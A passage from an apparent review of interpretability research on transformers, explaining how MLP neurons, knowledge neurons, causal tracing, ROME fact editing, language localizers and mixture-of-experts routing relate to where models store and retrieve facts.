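In the Wikipedia model, a typical text activated 10–50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In every layer, the token that the whole block promoted most differed from every individual neuron's top token on at least 68% of texts.

The sum of several value vectors can rank a token first even if none of them does so individually. Suppose one vector adds 3 to the score of "Paris", 2 to "Lyon" and 0 to "Rome", and another adds 0, 2 and 3. "Lyon" then scores highest, with 4 against 3 for each of the others. In the Wikipedia model, when the block's top token matched that of some neuron, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns, while other patterns require a combination of neurons.

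A block's combined output is also harder to interpret than the individual values. In the 2022 study, after annotators excluded themes such as punctuation and function words, 12% of the tokens that whole GPT-2 blocks promoted belonged to a theme, compared with 37% for single values.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

If neurons are polysemantic, a sparse autoencoder should find more interpretable units than the neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five language models with a standard set of benchmarks. It treated each neuron as a feature, with the neuron's activation as the feature's strength and its value as the feature's direction. The table shows some results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google.

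| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons only | Neurons of a random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a simple classifier that reads the features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| How well a written summary predicts when a feature is active | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Separation of correlated properties, such as gender and profession | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
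| Share of the block's output that the features reproduce | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Ye and colleagues stress that the differences between methods are mostly smaller than the variation between runs and settings. But the methods look less impressive next to an untrained network, which already scores 0.68 on summaries (last column). The autoencoder scores 0.10 higher and the neurons only 0.03 higher. Keeping only the ten most active neurons closes most of the gap between the two, but those ten neurons reproduce just 16% of the block's output.

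One of the researchers also rated 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from. The rater found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 neurons, 35 of the 50 autoencoder features, and 23 of the 50 features from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate the whole block. "Nearly as interpretable" fairly describes the ratings of neurons and autoencoder features, but mainly because most of both were unreadable. The stricter standard probably explains much of the contrast with the 160 readable keys of 2020, though the models differ too.

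### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a bolder claim for single neurons. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, on 27,738 facts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", each phrased in several ways. They scored every neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar n$ and adding up the change in $P$, the probability of the correct answer:

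$$\mathrm{Attr} = \bar n\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar n)}{\partial n}\,d\alpha = P(\bar n) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from calculus, so the score is the effect of a zero ablation. Dai and colleagues defined a fact's knowledge neurons as those that scored highly on most phrasings of it. They found an average of 4.13 per fact, but they had adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five, so the number is not evidence that facts are stored in so few neurons.

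Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, for example from 0.60 to 0.43. Doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Part of the drop is expected, because the score selects neurons for this effect. Activation on new text is a more independent test. The neurons' activation averaged 0.49 on web passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer blanked out. It averaged 0.02 on passages that mentioned only the subject. Facts about different relations shared almost no neurons, but two facts about the same relation shared an average of 1.23, so some of these neurons may respond to "capital of" in general and not to Ireland's capital.

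*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu et al., 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, it identified one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which often comes before plural nouns but is not grammatically plural ("scattered rioting" is fine). Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", or statistics about which words go together, rather than knowledge of facts or grammar.

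They also found that after zeroing the neurons, the model still picked the right determiner 94.8% of the time, down from 100%. For facts, they cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 2% to 48% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

A neuron for plurals is as specialized as a neuron for Dublin, so the objection from grammar does not count against specialization. Whether word statistics can amount to knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined. The small effects are a more serious problem for treating these neurons as separable parts, because the neurons contribute to an answer that mostly stays the same without them.

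### How many facts fit in a block

The easiest way to build a block that stores facts is to give each fact its own neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani et al., 2026) describes a block with three neurons for each pair of a subject and a possible answer. One neuron's key is the sum of the vectors for "Marie Curie" and "nationality", and its value is the vector for "Polish". The other two recover the relation and the subject in the same way. The vectors are all at right angles and $f$ squares its input, so a neuron that matches both the subject and the relation scores $(1+1)^2 = 4$, and a neuron that matches only one of them scores 1. A wrong answer can have at most two of these partial matches, so it scores at most 2, while the right answer scores at least 4.

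This is wasteful, because with 1,000 subjects and 1,000 answers the block needs three million neurons, and all of GPT-2 small has about 37,000. The information-theoretic minimum is much lower. Picking one of $F$ equally likely answers takes $\log_2 F$ bits, so $F$ facts take $F\log_2 F$ bits, and the number of parameters has to grow at least that fast if each holds a fixed number of bits. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) gives an explicit construction that comes close to this limit. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than that construction by having the block produce a short code for each answer and then expand it. They also found that blocks packed with more facts were harder for the rest of a transformer to use.

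Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, explain why. Attention never hands the block a perfectly clean key, so the right answer has to win by a clear margin. In their own construction, every fact is spread over all the neurons. The block's response to an input $z$ is roughly

$$\sum_{i=1}^{F} v_i\,(k_i\cdot z)^2$$

where $k_i$ and $v_i$ now stand for the key and value of fact $i$, not of a neuron. If $z$ is one of the stored keys, its own value gets a weight near 1, and the other facts add small errors. For a block with $m$ neurons and a stream of width $d$, with keys and values in random directions, the margin of the right answer is at least

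$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The block therefore works as long as its parameter count, which is proportional to $md$, keeps pace with $F\log F$. That matches the theoretical limit, and Garcia and colleagues argue that models with a neuron for each fact cannot reach it. Zeroing one neuron in such a block would weaken every fact a little and erase none, which would look a lot like the weak effects of zeroing knowledge neurons. It is still only a construction. Blocks trained in the ordinary way needed 6 to 10 times fewer parameters than even its best version, so training may well find something else.

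### Facts outside the block

These constructions take the vectors for subjects and answers as given. When a model can also learn those vectors, it may store the facts in them instead of in the MLP block. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's vector came to contain the sum of its answers' vectors, and the MLP block selected the answer to the question. The researchers then froze the trained block, invented a new set of facts and wrote the new answers into the subjects' vectors. The block answered many of the new questions correctly without retraining, which it could not have done if it had stored the old facts. The errors of models too small for the task also fit this account, since about four in five were correct answers to a different question about the same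 subject.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, reached a similar result by measuring capacity. They searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of random facts, $N$, and found that the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of $N$:

$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

A model with 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table could learn 49,920 facts. Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or about 150 bits for each of the 4,617 parameters, while a parameter normally takes up at most 32 bits during such training. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table, which held 99% of all the parameters. Counting all parameters, the larger models stored 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter, close to an earlier estimate of 2 for larger language models and below another estimate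 of 3.6.

Neither experiment shows that large language models keep facts in their embeddings. Both used a single token for each subject, whereas a real model usually has to combine several tokens into a name before it can retrieve facts about it. In five pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues could read facts about a subject from the residual stream at its last token, but much better in the middle and later layers than at the input. The early layers apparently add the facts, which could be the work of MLP blocks acting as memories. Later blocks might then select among those facts. The evidence for this in real models is only correlational.

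### One specialist, thousands, or an operation

A whole MLP block does not look like a specialist module. The blocks of one small model respond to last words, time ranges, military bases and television shows, so "memory" describes how a block computes rather than its purpose. The term is loose even as a description of the computation, because the selector that Ravfogel and colleagues found has the same equation but stores none of the facts it retrieves. It seems more accurate to say that MLP blocks perform a general-purpose operation, which compares the residual stream with learned directions and adds learned vectors in response. After training, that operation can store a fact, select one, or lower the score of a leading prediction, as late blocks do in the erasure that McGrath and colleagues described.

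Single neurons can be much more specialized, but most of those in the ratings by Ye and colleagues had no recognizable specialty. Those with a specialty are often as narrow as the attention unit that only predicts a repeated "you". Neurons work in parallel more freely than the functions inside one attention head because they don't have to share a fixed amount of attention weight. However, they are limited by interference because they all add their values to the same residual stream. In the formula by Garcia and colleagues, errors grow as a block of fixed size stores more facts. If MLP blocks contain modules of a useful size, these are more likely to be groups of neurons that work together than single neurons or whole blocks.

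## Where a model stores a fact

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". If MLP blocks work as memories, some block should supply that answer, and researchers should be able to find that block and change what it supplies. They have had success with both steps, but where they find a fact is a poor predictor of the best place to edit it.

### Restoring one state at a time

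*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which include "Space", "Need" and "le". The model loses track of the subject and usually gives a wrong answer.
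3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the experimenter overwrites the stream at one token and one layer with its clean value and lets the model continue.

The effect of that one state is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.401, that state's effect would be 0.4.

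Meng and colleagues repeated this for every token and layer on 1,000 facts. In GPT-2 XL, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers recovered much of this loss, as expected, because the model computes its answer from those states. Unexpectedly, recovery also peaked in the middle layers at the subject's last token ("le"), the first position where the model has processed the whole name. Restoring the state there at layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points.

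A clean state contains the subject's name as well as any facts about it, so this peak alone doesn't show where the facts come from. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They also restored an early state while holding the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted outputs. The early state then lost its effect, but holding the attention layers this way caused no similar loss. The answer evidently depends on what the middle MLP blocks compute from the name.

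Meng and colleagues proposed that each MLP block in the middle layers reads the subject and adds some of its properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these blocks could store any fact equally well.

The pattern also appears in newer models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced it in Gemma-2-2B, where the MLP blocks of layers 3 to 10 stood out most clearly from attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same location in models that fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. In those models every token can attend to the whole name, so the architecture gives the name's last token no advantage.

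### Writing a new fact into one block

To test their proposal, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by altering the output matrix $W$ of a single MLP block. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the activations of all the block's neurons as one key, $k$, and the block's output, $Wk$, as the value. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

1. Find the key. The experimenter runs the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averages the neuron activations at the last subject token. The result is $k_*$.
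2. Find the value. A search looks for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It also penalizes changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a landmark.
3. Write the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The vectors here are columns, and $C$ records how active the neurons are, individually and together, on Wikipedia text. The edit adds the difference between the desired output and the existing one, scaled by how closely the input key resembles the Space Needle's. For $k_*$ itself, the scale factor is exactly 1.

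Suppose the block has two neurons that are rarely active together, and $k_* = (1, 1)$. If both are equally active in ordinary text, a subject that activates only the first neuron gets half the change. If the first is usually twice as active as the second, that subject gets only 0.2 of the change, and one that activates only the second gets 0.8. The edit relies more on neurons that are less active in ordinary text.

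Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements to which the model had assigned a low probability. The table gives the results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer beats the true one (%) | Same, on reworded prompts (%) | True answer still wins for similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
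| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested whose edits carried over to new wordings without affecting other subjects. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote about his work with "a fellow physician", but the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, stayed the same. Edits generalized best at layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

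However, the edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that edits can also fail on natural questions, in free-form answers and after many earlier edits. A single edit can even ruin a model. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL to say that China is in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fiftyfold. The denominator in the formula was far from its normal size, which made the change to the matrix enormous. This happens with one-token subjects at the start of a prompt, and a later version of ROME fixes it.

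### When the edit and the trace disagree

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, but Hase and colleagues checked 652 facts one by one in GPT-J. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit this model. Some were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. ROME could still change them. Its edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability, and they worked slightly less well on facts with a larger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

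The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because tracing also added little when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer accounted for only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

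An edit may be able to override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. In an example from Benz and colleagues, "South" (for "South Africa") became the unedited GPT-2 XL's top continuation of "Elon Musk was born in" only at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the country to Germany, "Germany" was already the top continuation at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one case, but it fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that one strong edit can outweigh what many other layers contribute.

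Tracing may also be too imprecise to identify a single layer. Benz and colleagues traced "Seattle" to layer 18 with the wording "The Space Needle is located in downtown", but to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings of a fact about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. In *Moir* (2026), training a Qwen3 model to follow instructions moved its average peak from layer 8 to layer 14, though the facts themselves seem unlikely to have moved that far.

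Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing finds where the stream carries information about the answer, while editing finds where a change has the most effect. This distinction defends tracing, but it also means ROME's success is not evidence of where the model stores the original fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) reach the same conclusion more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* In their example, the best possible edits to a model's internal representations at random locations could be as effective as retraining the full model.

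Most edits target MLP blocks partly for a practical reason. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that attention writes a mixture of information from several positions, so an association added there can't be kept local. The success of MLP edits is therefore compatible with attention heads storing some facts too.

### Loading many facts and selecting one

Geva, Bastings and colleagues later studied how the answer gets from "le" to the end of the prompt in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They blocked attention from the last position to chosen tokens, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which states the relation ("is in downtown"), reduced it by 35–45%, with the critical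 layers coming earlier. Information about the relation apparently reaches the last position before information about the subject.

The residual stream at the subject's last token comes to hold much more than the subject's name. Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the unembedding matrix and examined the top 50 tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks at this position reduced that share by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. These experiments support the claim that MLP blocks load the facts, without relying on model editing.

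The model must then select one of these facts. In 68.2% of prompts, the answer ranked first among all tokens in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. Just before this extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's representation, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token.

Some attention heads also seem to store facts. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head's weights matched most strongly to one of the subject's tokens. These mappings appeared in 150 heads. The method is approximate because it applies the head to plain token embeddings rather than the enriched representations it normally receives. Still, the result is evidence against a strict division in which MLP blocks store facts and heads only move them.

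### Adding up weak contributions

*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) looked more closely at the end of the prompt, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. It found that the answer usually comes from several separate contributions, many of them too weak to produce it alone.

Subject heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes almost regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still promotes "basketball". Relation heads attend to words like "country of" and promote many countries, with no preference for the right one. Mixed heads do both, and MLP blocks at the last token also promote many answers of the right kind. With invented numbers, the Space Needle prompt might work like this:

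| Candidate | Added because of the subject | Added because of the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| tower | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Boston | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two sources single out "Seattle" only when added together. An experimenter who measured only the logit difference between "Seattle" and "Boston" would miss the relation heads, because they raise both cities' logits equally.

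Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could memorize the multiples of 6. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 point for numbers divisible by 2, another could add 1 point for numbers divisible by 3, and a constant could subtract 1.5, so that only multiples of 6 score above zero. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models tend to learn such sums because several shallow circuits are easier to build than one deep circuit.

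This means that heads in the last stage need not extract exactly the right fact about the subject, because a rough list of facts about the subject and a rough list of cities can overlap on the answer. The additive account is compatible with the earlier one, since the relation also affects where some subject heads attend. The evidence for the additive account comes from a small, handwritten set of facts, and preliminary results suggest that the output of relation heads depends more on the subject in larger models.

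### Early attention in Qwen models

Most of this work used GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from several families, using 100 facts in each experiment. When they restored single components at the subject's last token, early MLP blocks mattered most in GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models derived from them, early attention layers also had large effects.

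Choe and colleagues then restored the state at that token but kept either the attention output or the MLP output at its corrupted value in the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much this reduced the recovery.

| Model | Attention held (%) | MLP held (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

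By this test, MLP blocks dominate in Qwen as well. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can go around a blocked attention layer. They prefer a third test, which sets the outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token to zero and counts how many of the model's top tokens relate to the subject. Removing early attention greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models. But it did so in Llama-3.2-3B too, and one of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results, so the difference doesn't correspond exactly to model family.

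A large drop doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because early attention also gathers the parts of a name at its last token, and a model that can't assemble "Space Needle" can't look up facts about it. But Choe and colleagues found the same pattern in a Qwen model with one-token subjects, which have no parts to gather, so assembling names can't be the full explanation. They couldn't trace the difference to the size of the MLP blocks, the number of heads, the type of attention or the vocabulary. The results are good evidence that early attention has a larger role in many Qwen models, but they don't show what that role is.

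### More than one route to the same answer

If a fact were stored in one layer, the subject's representation would need little processing by other layers. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested this in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, using 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first looked for the earliest layer after which the subject's representation could stay frozen without changing the answer. In the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, the subject is "Angela Merkel" and the answer is "German". The earliest such layer was on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

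They then looked for layers the name could skip on the way there. In skipped layers, they gave the model activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers for Merkel. The shortest routes they found averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding as a step. Routes skipped at least one layer for 33% of the facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen.

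When Hochman and colleagues allowed routes to end later, they found a different, longer route through deeper layers for more than 80% of facts in each model. For about a third of the facts, they could also join the beginning of one route to the end of another and the model still answered correctly. This resembles the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues saw on factual prompts, but it occurs while the model builds its representation of the subject rather than at the end of the prompt.

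It also offers another explanation for why tracing and editing give different results. If the name has to pass through several steps, an edit can succeed at any of them, wherever the fact is stored. However, a necessary layer may only convert the name into a form that a later layer can use, so the experiment supports distributed processing more strongly than distributed storage. Hochman and colleagues also don't know whether the model uses the alternative routes without intervention.

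### Blocks, a band or a distributed process

The best-supported view is that a band of early-to-middle MLP blocks does most of the loading of facts, at the subject's last token. This view doesn't assign individual facts to individual blocks. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) also supports a division of labor in which attention identifies a sequence and MLP blocks store what the model has memorized about it. The architecture doesn't require this division, since Ravfogel and colleagues constructed a transformer without MLP blocks in which one attention head per relation selects the right fact. In trained models, attention heads do much of the selecting and probably store some facts too, so recall is distributed across heads and MLP blocks.

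Dehaene and Naccache want a workspace to draw on several systems, including long-term memory, and the band is a better candidate for that memory than any single neuron or block. The band also works automatically. Because a model reads from left to right, it loads facts about the Space Needle before it reaches the words that ask for a city, and it can do the same for several names in a text at once. It can select an answer only after reading the rest of the prompt.

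It is much less clear that the band is separable. Removing ten MLP blocks would probably damage much more than factual recall, and Geva and colleagues measured only how the removal affected information about the subject. Most editing research also covers only simple facts with a subject, a relation and an answer. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether other things a model learns are localized in the same way.

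## Units selective for language, and mixture-of-experts blocks

Dehaene's processors handle whole abilities, such as recognizing faces, whereas most of the heads and neurons described so far perform a single small operation. Researchers have looked for larger specialized components in two ways. Some use tests from brain imaging to find groups of units that support language or reasoning in ordinary models. Others study mixture-of-experts models, whose MLP blocks are divided into separate parts, only a few of which process each token.

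### A language test from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the brain's language network with a short experiment called a localizer. A person in a scanner reads sentences and then strings of made-up words, and the regions that respond more strongly to the sentences count as the language network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran this test on language models, using 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words.

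A unit in their study is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer. A Llama model with 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers therefore has 131,072 units. They scored each unit with a t-statistic:

$$t = \frac{m_S - m_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/240 + s_N^2/240}}$$

Here $m_S$ and $m_N$ are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, and $s_S^2$ and $s_N^2$ are the variances. A unit that averages 0.6 on sentences and 0.4 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, scores 4.4. A unit whose averages differ by 2, with a standard deviation of 10 on both, scores only 2.2 because its difference is less reliable.

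AlKhamissi and colleagues then ablated the highest-scoring units in ten models. Removing 0.125% of the units (164 in the Llama model) lowered scores on language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. After they removed the top 1%, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it finished the sentence normally when they removed a random 1% instead. The selected units also responded more weakly to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences, as the human language network does. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies the approach to individual grammatical rules and finds the overlap described in its title.

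The random control is fairly weak, since some units may matter for every task and the localizer may pick more of them than a random selection would. AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that a model without its language units can't understand questions on any subject. People with damage to the language network often keep their arithmetic and general reasoning, but a text-only model receives every problem through language, so this ablation can't show whether its reasoning uses separate units.

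### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

The same team tried two more localizers. They compared hard with easy arithmetic to find units for demanding reasoning. They compared ten stories about a character's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map to find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. They expected the ablations to reduce performance most on difficult math problems and on questions about false beliefs. Only three of ten models showed this pattern for math, and four for theory of mind.

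Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated these tests on 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters (*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, 2025). Removing the top 1% of units did not hurt performance significantly more than removing random units or the least active ones. On one math benchmark, removing the least active units hurt performance the most. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units selected by the arithmetic localizer hurt performance more than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer.

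A strong response is therefore a poor guide to a unit's function in these models. A unit may respond to stories about beliefs even if later layers don't use its response when the model answers the question.

### Separate neurons for four abilities

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by how strongly they responded. For each of 46 tasks, they wrote pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by

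$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation and $L$ is the logit difference between the two answers. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one problem and 1 on the other, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the logit difference, the score is 0.4. This approximates activation patching, without a separate run for every neuron.

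They selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Tasks that use the same ability shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks that use different abilities shared 3.0%. They then removed the neurons for one task and measured the effect on the other tasks.

| Ability | Number of tasks | Accuracy drop on tasks of the same ability (%) | Accuracy drop on tasks of other abilities (%) |
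|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code) | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The main ablation replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the alternative problem. This could hide some damage, because two physics problems may have the same grammar. Neurons that respond to grammar would then have similar values on both, and swapping those values would change little. However, Han and colleagues report similar results when they replaced activations with averages or zeros, which removes much of this concern. After they removed the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason.

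Two results suggest that shared vocabulary, such as words for people in social problems and objects in physical ones, isn't the only reason tasks look related. GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, although it represents the meanings of the words in them. Han and colleagues also found that shared neurons carried information beyond the similarity of the prompts.

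Four of the six models also appear in the study by Jamaa and colleagues, so model size can't explain why only one study found separate systems. Differences in method probably explain it. Han and colleagues chose neurons by causal effect, compared more closely matched problems, and looked inside MLP blocks instead of at the combined output of each layer.

Their result is the best evidence so far that ordinary transformers develop neurons specialized for whole abilities. Still, most of the top neurons for two tasks of the same ability differ, so each ability looks more like a group of overlapping circuits than one fixed set of neurons. The comparison with the brain is also partly hypothetical, because researchers have not scanned people doing many of the 46 tasks.

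The neurons for all four abilities are concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, which would allow them to process the same text at once. Han and colleagues suggest that this is why models have separate neurons for each ability. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require logic, physics and an understanding of motives, and shared neurons could cause interference. The experiments tested one task at a time, so this explanation is a conjecture.

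### Attention heads and regions of the cortex

Another way to compare models with the brain is to test whether a component's output can predict brain activity. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain*, Kumar, Sumers and colleagues (2024) used scans of 63 people listening to stories. They ran the same stories through BERT and fitted a regression to predict activity in small patches of cortex from the outputs of BERT's 144 attention heads.

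The weight given to each head differed between brain regions, most clearly according to how far back the head attends. Heads that attend to distant words had more weight in prefrontal regions and the front of the left temporal lobe. Some heads whose outputs contained information about direct objects were also better at predicting activity in the angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain.

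Two controls support the claim that the division into heads matters. Two main patterns accounted for 92% of the variation in the heads' regression weights across brain regions, but only 17% when Kumar and colleagues shuffled those weights among the heads within each layer. The correspondence between grammatical information and brain activity also disappeared with an untrained BERT.

A head's output can predict a brain region's activity without the two performing the same function, because both process the same story. Suppose a head responds to how long ago the speaker introduced a character, while a region becomes more active as the listener has more to remember. Both quantities may rise as the story goes on, so the head would predict the region's activity. The regression also learns separate weights for each region, so a good fit only shows that the head's output contains information related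 to the region's activity.

Kumar and colleagues accept that better prediction doesn't make a model a good account of the brain. They found no one-to-one mapping between heads, grammatical relations and regions. The correspondence was stronger in GPT-2 but less specific to particular regions. They did not intervene on the heads or the brain, so their results are weaker evidence about function than the ablations by Han and colleagues.

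### How a router divides the MLP block

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains $N$ small MLP blocks, called experts, in place of one large block. A small network called a router gives every expert a score for the current token and selects a few of the highest-scoring ones. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not select.

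Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router selects two. A softmax over the selected scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer adds $0.73E_1(x) + 0.27E_2(x)$ to the residual stream. The other two experts don't run. Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, selects two of the eight experts in each layer, and many newer models select a smaller share. Developers chose this design mainly to save computation. They fix the boundaries between experts, but ordinary training doesn't specify what each expert should do.

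### Subjects, tokens or narrow tasks

In 2024, Mixtral's developers found little sign that its experts specialize by subject, despite their name. Each expert's share of tokens was similar across different kinds of text, and routing followed syntax more closely than topic. Other researchers have found experts that are used more for particular subjects.

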